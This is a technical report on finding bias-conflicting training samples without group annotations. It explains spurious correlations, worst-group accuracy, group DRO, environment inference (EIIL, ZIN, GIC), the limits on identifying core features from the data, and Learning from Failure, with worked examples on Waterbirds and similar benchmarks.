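# Finding biased training samples without group annotations

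## Biased samples, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and an input feature that is not part of what the label means. Classifiers readily learn such links because ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) cites image models for pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. A model like this can score well on average and still fail consistently on samples where the link does not hold. Those samples are the ones worth finding, but usually nobody has recorded which ones they are.

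The standard test case is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) and built so that the link between bird type and background has a known strength. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of an existing photo collection, sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got the matching background. The counts in the table come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). The last column, added here, is for a hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water.

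| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all right |

That classifier has learned nothing about birds, but it gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right (95.0%) and the other 240 wrong.

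### The terms

The background here is the *spurious attribute*, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The bird is the *core feature*, which defines the label and keeps predicting it when the data change. A *group* is the set of all samples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. A *group label*, or group annotation, records which group a sample belongs to. A sample is *bias-aligned* if its spurious attribute predicts the correct label (a waterbird on water) and *bias-conflicting* if it predicts a wrong one (a waterbird on land).

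Writers use the phrase "biased sample" in two opposite senses. Some mean a sample that carries the correlation, since such samples teach the model its bias. Others mean a sample that breaks the correlation, since the bias causes errors on those samples. Advice to "upweight the biased samples" can therefore mean opposite things. This report calls the first kind "bias-aligned" and the second "bias-conflicting", and finding biased samples always means finding the bias-conflicting ones. The problem itself also has several names. Ye and colleagues list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones because the terminology differs.

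In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write a classifier's probability for a label as a product of three factors: the evidence from the core features, how much more common the attribute is with that label than overall, and how common the label is. The last two factors measure how strongly the attribute alone points to the label. A water background occurs with 95.0% of waterbirds and 25.9% of all images, a ratio of 3.67. Waterbirds are 23.2% of the training set, so the probability of "waterbird" given a water background is 3.67 × 0.232, or about 85%. For a land background, the probability of "landbird" is 98.4%. The background therefore misleads most strongly on the 56 waterbirds on land, which are also the rarest images and have the rarer label.

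### Average loss and worst-group loss

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label, $a$ for the spurious attribute and $g = (y, a)$ for the group. Let $n$ be the number of training samples, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, and $\ell(\theta; (x, y))$ the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one sample. The average loss within a group is

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

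*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. It minimizes the average loss over all samples, which is the same as a weighted average over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

The second form shows the trouble. Waterbirds on land enter with a weight of 1.2%, so a model can neglect them almost for free.

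*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, $\min_g \Pr(\hat y = y \mid g)$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction. The background-only classifier scores zero. Real networks score higher, but still far below their average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group, because it often misclassified new images of waterbirds on land.

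The 97.3% is an average that weights each group by its share of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that they would have enough rare images to measure. The background-only classifier would score 50% on the test images without the weighting, but scores 95% with it. A random sample of the training data as large as the validation set (1,199 images) would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single mistake would change that group's accuracy by seven points. Anyone using an ordinary random split has this problem, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that it would make tuning on worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

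*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

This guards against every possible change in the mix of groups, because no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst group. The algorithm keeps one weight per group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the sample's group. It therefore needs a group label for every training sample, but none at test time.

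The formula alone does not produce robustness, because a large network can drive the training loss to nearly zero in every group. The maximum is then nearly zero too, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. On CelebA, a face dataset described below, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, ERM got 25.0% and group DRO 88.3%. A strong penalty on large weights worked about as well (37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO). On Waterbirds, they raised worst-group accuracy further, from 84.6% to 90.5%, by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which accounts for the greater risk of overfitting a small group.

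Group DRO with true labels is the usual yardstick for methods that do without them. The *share of the gap closed* is a method's gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM, divided by the gain that true group labels give. These are the worst-group test accuracies that Liu and colleagues report:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.4% | 18.8 |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 88.9% | 41.7 |
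| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 77.7% | 9.8 |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.9% | 12.5 |

The measure depends on which ERM baseline is used. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds, not 72.6%, with the same 91.4% for group DRO. A method that reached 82% would close half of the gap if the baseline were 72.6%, and about two thirds if it were 63.7%.

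### Scoring the detector

Worst-group accuracy evaluates the final classifier, while detection recall and precision evaluate the list of flagged samples. *Detection recall* is the share of bias-conflicting samples that the method flags, and *detection precision* is the share of flagged samples that are bias-conflicting. If a method flags 400 Waterbirds training images, including 200 of the 240 bias-conflicting ones, its recall is 83% and its precision is 50%. Flagging every image would give perfect recall and 5% precision, so 5% is the baseline for precision on this dataset.

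Published figures do not always use these definitions. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 19.1% on Waterbirds, but they count only the worst group, waterbirds on land, as correct detections. They count landbirds on water as false alarms, although these are also bias-conflicting.

### The other test datasets

**CelebA** consists of celebrity faces labeled blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Liu and colleagues also count non-blond women as a minority group, but the group sizes don't support this. Blond people make up 15% of the training set and the largest group 44%, so each of the two non-blond groups must make up at least 41%. Women in CelebA are roughly three times as likely to be non-blond as blond, so a classifier given only gender would be most accurate if it predicted "not blond"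 for everybody. Gender changes the probability of being blond but never makes "blond" the likelier label, as water does for "waterbird", so CelebA in effect tests whether a method can find blond men.

**MultiNLI** consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*), which crowd workers tended to write when asked for a contradiction. The three labels, with and without negation, make six groups. The smallest, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, but ERM does worst on neutral with negation.

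**CivilComments** contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, and each identity is paired with each label to give 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues ran it on four coarser groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions any identity.

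**Colored MNIST** consists of handwritten digits, tinted so that color, the spurious attribute, correlates with the label in training. The label is either the digit or a coarser class of digits. Versions differ in the number of classes and the strength of this correlation.

**UrbanCars** has two spurious attributes, the background and a nearby object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) pasted urban cars (such as sedans) and country cars (such as trucks) onto urban or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a fire plug or a cow. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%. The paper's supplement lists 4,000 training images per class, so neither attribute matches in ten images per class. ERM's average accuracy is 97.6%, but it drops by 15.3 points when only the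 background conflicts with the label, 11.2 when only the object does, and 69.2 when both do. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps the same correlations but reports 1,000 images each for validation and testing, while the supplement reports 500. The difference would be explained if the supplement's 500 is a count per class.

Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds and CelebA under spurious correlation, but MultiNLI and CivilComments only under rare attributes or rare classes. A model can do badly on a group just because the group is rare, even when no attribute is misleading. The accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for MultiNLI seem inconsistent with this classification. Negation raises ERM's accuracy on contradictions from 77.0% to 94.5% and lowers it on neutral pairs from 81.8% to 67.9%, as reliance on negation words would. The pattern on CivilComments looks more like the effect of a rare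 class. ERM does poorly on toxic comments whichever identity they mention, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO. Success on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a method finds bias-conflicting samples.

### Why group labels are missing, and three levels of supervision

One reason is that labeling groups takes a lot of work. To label the groups in CivilComments, annotators must check every comment for every identity. The version that Yang and colleagues use has 148,304 training comments and eight identities, which means about 1.2 million judgments. Another reason is that the attribute may be sensitive. Gender, religion and ethnicity are common spurious attributes, and an organization may have no right to record them, or may not want to.

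The hardest case is a correlation that nobody has thought of, because no budget for group labels helps if nobody knows which attribute to label. ImageNet had such a correlation despite being one of the most studied image collections in the field. Li and colleagues noticed that many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When they overlaid a similar watermark on all of the validation images, the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

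Methods differ in how many group labels they assume, and comparisons between them mean little unless the level is the same.

- **Group labels on the training data.** Group DRO works here. The validation set normally has group labels as well.
- **Group labels on the validation data only.** The method trains without them, and the practitioner uses them to choose settings such as the length of training. The default validation sets are two to ten times smaller than the training sets, Liu and colleagues note, so this is much cheaper, but somebody must still know what the spurious attribute is.
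- **No group labels at all.** Settings then have to rest on some substitute, such as the accuracy on the worst class.

Many methods whose authors say they work without group labels belong to the middle level. Li and colleagues, for instance, list several as inferring their own labels, but chose the stopping point for each by its worst-group validation accuracy, which they computed from the true labels of both attributes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists group DRO and the method of Liu and colleagues among those that need group annotations for training or validation. It adds that the task is impossible in general without side information, because two causal accounts can fit the same training data but differ on which feature is stable.

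### Detect, then retrain

Most methods that train without group labels have two stages. The first stage trains a *reference model*, which is used only to flag samples that are likely to be bias-conflicting. The flag and the class label together give each sample an *inferred group*, so landbirds and waterbirds are each split into flagged and unflagged groups. The second stage trains a new model on the same data with these groups in place of the true ones, either through group DRO or by giving the flagged samples more weight. Liu and colleagues use about the simplest version, flagging the samples that a briefly trained ERM model misclassifies and repeating them in the second training run.

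The inferred groups will contain mistakes, so the plan makes sense only if the second stage can tolerate some. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA suggests that it can. They withheld gender from group DRO and instead supplied the attribute "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, for 64 groups in all. Worst-group accuracy over the four true groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM, so the wrong groups closed 84% of the gap between ERM and group DRO with the true attribute. However, lipstick is a close proxy for gender and came from the dataset's existing annotations, whereas a reference model has to produce its proxy from the training data alone.

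## Check whether the data can reveal the bias at all

The inputs and labels in training data do not record which features are spurious, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that in general they do not contain this information even implicitly. It is therefore worth checking whether the data can reveal the bias before choosing a detection method.

### One distribution, two explanations

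Their example has a binary label and two binary features, called shape and color here. The data pool two equally large *environments*, meaning parts of the data in which the spurious attribute is related to the label differently. Two processes could have produced them:

- **Shape is the core feature.** The label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. The color matches the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.
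- **Color is the core feature.** The label matches the color with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of images of each kind:

| What matches the label | Shape core, env. 1 | Shape core, env. 2 | Color core, env. 1 | Color core, env. 2 | Pooled, either way |
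|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Color only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Anyone who knows which of the two environments each image came from can find the reliable feature by checking which one matches the label equally often in both. Once the images are pooled, the data are identical whichever feature is reliable, so collecting more doesn't help.

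A detector that assumes the wrong core feature can do no better than chance. The bias-conflicting images are the 15% whose color disagrees with the label if shape is the core feature, or the 25% whose shape disagrees if color is. Suppose a detector flags the images whose color disagrees, but color is the core feature. Both features disagree with the label in 3.75% of images, so the detector's precision is 0.0375/0.15 = 25% and its recall is 0.0375/0.25 = 15%, the same as it would get by flagging 15% of the images at random.

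Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalizes the example. Let $X_v$ be the core features, defined as the direct causes of the label $Y$, and $X_s$ the spurious ones, with $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. Then the features can also be divided into core features $X'_v$, which include some of $X_s$, and spurious features $X'_s$, and this division generates the same $P(X, Y)$ with suitable noise.

So no procedure that uses only inputs and labels can be right about every process that might have produced them. This includes methods based on losses, gradients or the order of learning, which are all computed from the same inputs and labels. Such methods may still work on a particular dataset, but their success depends on a fact about the dataset that the data cannot establish. The theorem also does not account for human knowledge. In the pooled data, shape and color disagree in 32.5% of images, and somebody who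 knows that the labels are supposed to record digits can tell that color is the spurious feature.

### What environments make possible

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how to use environments when they are known. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version trains a model $\Phi$ on

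$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies the model's output and stays fixed at 1. Its gradient measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if the model were more confident or less.

In the process where shape is the core feature, a classifier that uses only color, fitted to the pooled data, assigns its predictions a probability of 0.85. This is too high in environment 1, where color is right 80% of the time, and too low in environment 2, where it is right 90% of the time. With the usual logistic loss, the gradients are +0.087 and −0.087. A classifier that uses only shape assigns 0.75, which is correct in both environments, so its gradients are zero. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore makes shape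 the better choice, although it lowers training accuracy from 85% to 75%.

The penalty only approximates the principle. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when color is the stable feature.

### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel turned the penalty around to find environments that nobody had recorded. Their method, EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) describe in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, has three steps:

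1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training sample $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the penalty as large as possible for the frozen model:
$$\max_{q} \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \tilde R^e(w \circ \tilde\Phi, q) \right\|, \qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i).$$
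3. Fix the assignments and train a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

With two classes and a logistic loss, sample $i$ contributes $-m_i/(1+e^{m_i})$ to the gradient, where $m_i$ is the log-odds that the reference model gives to the correct label. This is negative for samples the model gets right and positive for those it gets wrong. Contributions with opposite signs cancel, so the penalty in step 2 (summed over both environments) is largest when one environment holds the correctly classified samples and the other holds the mistakes. Creager and colleagues observed such a split on CivilComments, where they used a faster approximate version of step 2. Liu and colleagues use the same split but obtain it by a different method.

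If the reference model relies on the spurious attribute alone, its mistakes are exactly the bias-conflicting samples. Creager and colleagues prove that separating these mistakes from the correct predictions violates invariance as much as any split can. The proof also suggests why a fully trained reference model can be a poor choice, since a model that fits every training label makes no mistakes to separate. On Waterbirds, they got better environments from partly trained reference models, and they suspect that ERM learns easy features such as the background early.

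EIIL did well in its developers' tests. On Colored MNIST, it reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM using the environments supplied with the dataset. Label noise limits even a perfect classifier to 75% there. On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by retraining with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Using true group labels gave 84.6%, so the inferred environments closed about three quarters of the gap.

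### The same data with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues put EIIL to the test that their example calls for. The standard Colored MNIST follows the process in which shape is the core feature. They built a second version, MCOLOR, in which color is the core feature and the pooled training data relate shape, color and label in the same way. In both versions the spurious attribute matches the label only 10% of the time at test. These are the test accuracies:

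| Method | Environments known | Shape is core | Color is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF, short for "learning from failure", gives more weight to samples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

In both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, color matches the label in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%, so the ERM reference model relies on color. Because the two training sets are in effect the same, EIIL treats color as unstable in both and trains a model that uses shape. That is the right choice for Colored MNIST but the wrong one for MCOLOR, where a classifier that used only shape would score about 10%.

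Creager and colleagues had found the same dependence by varying the label noise on Colored MNIST. When they flipped more than 20% of the labels, color predicted the label better than shape, and EIIL beat IRM. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape was the better predictor, so ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. With a hand-coded color classifier as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL's success therefore depends on which feature the reference model has learned, and the risk of failure is greatest when ERM already performs well.

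A reference model that uses both kinds of feature can also reduce accuracy. In one of Lin and colleagues' synthetic tests, the spurious attribute matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM.

### The assumptions that fill the gap

Every method that works from inputs and labels alone adds an assumption about how spurious attributes differ from core features.

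- *The attribute is learned sooner.* Methods that use a small or briefly trained model depend on this, including that of Liu and colleagues. There is a proof that strong spurious features are learned first in certain settings, but a core feature that is simpler than the spurious one would reverse the order and the flags with it.
- *The attribute is stronger.* On Colored MNIST, color predicts the training labels better than shape does. A rare or weak spurious attribute can still cause errors without being the best predictor.
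- *The attribute dominates the reference model.* EIIL needs this, as do methods based on held-out mistakes, such as XRM. Sooner and stronger are two possible reasons why it might hold.
- *The attribute varies more.* Heterogeneous risk minimization clusters the data and depends on spurious features differing more between clusters than core features do, as Lin and colleagues point out.

An assumption about the relative strength of core and spurious features has to specify which is stronger. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) give an example where the core feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time, while the spurious one disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. After pooling, both disagree 20% of the time, so swapping them changes nothing. To exclude such cases, they require that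 every spurious feature varies between environments and that the core and spurious features keep the same order of strength in every environment. They write that this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but color is the stronger predictor in both environments there, whether it is core or spurious, so a constant order alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Their method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to the spurious features, which is the same assumption made earlier about the reference model.

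### Recorded variables as extra information

The alternative is to add information, some of which may have existed before the data was prepared. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling destroyed the record of what was stable from writer to writer. Splitting the data at random does not recover it, because random halves follow the same distribution. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can produce real differences, but may also make the core feature look unstable.

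Lin and colleagues set out which variables are safe to split on. Their method, also called ZIN, takes an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each sample, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns samples to environments, choosing the split on which the current model looks least invariant, while the model learns to be invariant across that split. Writing $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed variables are known, the two conditions on $Z$ are:

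$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for every spurious feature } X_s^k \text{ and some } \rho.$$

$Z$ must provide no information about the label beyond what the core features provide, and for every spurious feature, it must allow some split that shows the feature is unstable. Under further assumptions about the features and the model class, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and that the method selects the wrong features if either one fails. EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns each sample separately and can therefore sort samples by their labels.

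Because the core features are unknown at this stage, practitioners can't test these conditions directly and have to argue for them from how the data arose. A variable that directly causes the label, or results from it, is unsuitable as $Z$. In the paper's land-cover experiment, for example, using latitude and longitude as $Z$ gave 66.1% accuracy on African locations, which were absent from training, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Using climate variables, which also carry information about the land cover itself, gave 62.5%, below EIIL's 64.8%.

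Several weak variables can help more than one. In a version of CelebA where the label is smiling and the spurious attribute is gender, ERM and ZIN with one auxiliary attribute both had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with true gender labels. However, human annotators supplied the seven attributes, so the method still required annotation. One of the attributes, high cheekbones, seems a doubtful choice of $Z$ because smiling may lead annotators to record it.

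### A second dataset with a different mix

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, get the extra information from a *comparison dataset*, in which the groups occur in different proportions. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output $\hat y_s$ is meant to be the spurious attribute. With labels for the comparison data, it minimizes

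$$H(y^{tr}, \hat y_s^{tr}) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P(y^{tr} \mid \hat y_s^{tr}) \,\|\, P(y^{c} \mid \hat y_s^{c})\right),$$

where $tr$ marks training data and $c$ comparison data. The cross-entropy $H$ rewards predictions that match the training labels. The KL divergence measures how differently the prediction and the label are related in the two datasets, and the minus sign rewards a large difference. A classifier that used the bird in Waterbirds would do well on the cross-entropy but gain nothing from the divergence, whereas one that used the background would gain from both. If the comparison data have no labels, GIC compares the distributions of the image features instead.

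When the training and comparison data have the same mix of groups, the divergence contributes nothing and GIC reduces to ERM-based inference, as Han and Zou acknowledge. For the comparison data, they suggest a validation set, unlabeled test data, or a new sample drawn from the training data with an ERM model's mistakes over-represented. This resample contains no new information, so using it again assumes that ERM's mistakes are the bias-conflicting samples. A comparison set can also mislead if its classes have different frequencies or its annotators followed different rules, because even a core feature may then relate differently to the label.

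Han and Zou report that GIC finds more than 60% of the minority-group samples on all four of their datasets and more than 80% on three. On Waterbirds, retraining with group DRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.2% with GIC's inferred groups, 77.2% with EIIL's groups and 89.9% with true group labels. But Waterbirds favors GIC, because the comparison data was its evenly split validation set, whose group mix is very different from the training set's. On CelebA, where the mixes are very similar, GIC's groups beat EIIL's by only 0.4 points with labeled comparison data and trailed by 2 points without those labels. Han and Zou also used group labels on the validation data to choose the number of training epochs, which places these results in the middle level of supervision.

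### When the inferred groups are good enough

A split can correctly reflect one spurious attribute and still be inadequate for retraining. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two necessary criteria for methods that impose invariance across inferred groups.

*Falsity exposure* requires that no part of the spurious information predicts the label equally well in every group. If a function $h(X_s)$ of the spurious features has the same $P(Y \mid h(X_s), g)$ in every group $g$, then $P(Y \mid h(X_s))$ must equal $P(Y)$. Otherwise a model can keep using $h(X_s)$ without penalty. The condition fails when two spurious attributes differ in strength and are independent given the label, because EIIL's split follows the stronger one and the weaker one predicts the label equally well in both groups. In UrbanCars, for example, if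 the reference model relied only on the background, the split would separate images with matching backgrounds from those with conflicting ones, but the nearby object would still match the car in 95% of images in each group.

*Label balance* requires the same label proportions in every group. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues ran EIIL's inference on MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Given the same core features, the odds of the first label are then about 17 times higher in the first group, so even a classifier that used only core features would look unstable. They fix this by forming groups in which the reference model's prediction is independent of the label, then weighting the samples so that the labels balance. They prove that this works if the reference model captures the spurious information perfectly.

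Standard benchmarks can hide both problems. Colored MNIST has one spurious attribute and balanced labels, and Chen, Xiong and colleagues show that EIIL's split of it satisfies both criteria. A perfect split of Waterbirds nearly achieves label balance too, with 3.31 landbirds per waterbird among the bias-aligned images and 3.29 among the bias-conflicting ones. This happens because both kinds of bird match their backgrounds at almost the same rate. Few naturally collected datasets will be this regular.

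### Known environments can fail too

Even true environment labels do not guarantee success. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a model in which features and label follow Gaussian distributions and are linearly related. They measure the diversity of the environments by $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the core features. (It has nothing to do with the weight $\gamma$ in GIC.) If the spurious features are related to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features. If the environments do differ, and differ in enough directions to expose every spurious feature, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

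$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of core dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the samples needed, while halving the number of environments only doubles them. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

The other obstacle is computation, though for most practitioners it matters less than the diversity result. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a moderate number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can. They assume that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard, and do not derive this from established hardness results. The result also covers only the worst case, and they list structures that make the problem tractable, such as spurious features whose correlations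 with the label visibly change between environments.

A simple diagnostic is to measure each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and take the range from lowest to highest. Zhou and colleagues do this for the last hidden layer of an ERM model and summarize the ranges by their median. On Waterbirds, the median rose from 0.22 to 0.42 when they removed a strong background correlation that the environments had shared, and IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%. This is weak support for the diagnostic, because ERM's own accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, as one would expect when there is less bias to learn. The median can also miss an attribute that only a few features encode, so it is sensible to check the largest ranges too.

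### Questions to answer before starting

1. Can someone state what the label is supposed to mean, precisely enough to judge whether a given feature belongs to it? If not, a detector may find a real split in the data, but nobody will know which side is bias-conflicting.
2. Does the ERM model do worse on data from another source? If its accuracy holds up, it may have learned the core feature, and upweighting its mistakes could make it worse.
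3. Is there a reason to expect the suspected attribute to be easier to learn than the core feature? Backgrounds and watermarks usually are. A subtle attribute that competes with an obvious core feature is a bad case for any method based on a reference model.
4. Did the samples come from different places, times, devices or annotators, and does a record of this survive? If so, check whether that variable could affect the label directly or result from it, and reject it if it could.
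5. Is there another dataset, even an unlabeled one, in which the suspected attribute is probably distributed differently? A random held-out part of the training data will not do.
6. If environments are available, how much do the correlations between features and label change from one to the next? If they hardly change, look for a more different source before collecting more samples from the same ones.
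7. Could there be more than one spurious attribute? If so, plan to repeat the detection after retraining, and count the labels in each inferred group every time.

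## Flag the samples that a limited model gets wrong

EIIL creates its environments largely by separating a reference model's mistakes from its correct predictions. The oldest family of detection methods uses the mistakes directly. These methods deliberately limit the reference model, through its loss function, training time, size or data, so that it learns the spurious attribute but little of the core feature. A sample that such a model gets wrong is likely to be bias-conflicting.

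### Learning from Failure: exaggerate the bias

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first tested when a spurious attribute does harm. They used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colors, in which the color matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to recognize the digits scored 50.3% on test images with unrelated colors, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the task was to recognize the color instead, with the digit as the spurious attribute, the network scored 99.97%. They concluded that networks rely on a spurious attribute only when it is easier to learn than the intended one, and that this reliance is strongest early in training.

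Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side on the same batches. The biased network $f_B$ minimizes the *generalized cross-entropy* (GCE),

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, GCE becomes the ordinary cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$. The factor $p_y^{\,q}$ in the gradient is close to 1 for samples that the network already gets right with confidence and close to 0 for samples that it gets badly wrong.

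Suppose there are two classes, the color matches the label in 95% of images, and the network uses only color and gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that the color suggests. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient from each sample on the logit of its label has size $1 - p_y$, which is 0.05 for a bias-aligned image and 0.95 for a bias-conflicting one. There are 19 times as many bias-aligned images, so the opposing gradients cancel and the confidence stays at 0.95. With $q = 0.7$, the value that Nam and colleagues used, the bias-aligned image keeps 96% of its gradient but the bias-conflicting one keeps only 12%. The total gradient from the bias-aligned images is now nearly 8 times as large as the total from the bias-conflicting ones, and the two balance again only at a confidence of about 99.995%. At that confidence, a bias-conflicting image has about a thousandth of the gradient it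 would have under cross-entropy, so it does little to make the network learn the shapes.

The second network, $f_D$, trains with cross-entropy, but LfF multiplies each sample's loss by a *relative difficulty* weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

The table works this out for one easy and one hard sample, with probabilities chosen to represent an early stage of training.

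| | Easy (bias-aligned) | Hard (bias-conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| $f_B$'s probability for the correct label | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Factor on $f_B$'s gradient, $p_y^{0.7}$ | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| $f_B$'s cross-entropy | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| $f_D$'s probability for the correct label | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| $f_D$'s cross-entropy | 0.357 | 0.916 |
| Weight $W$ in $f_D$'s training | 0.13 | 0.77 |

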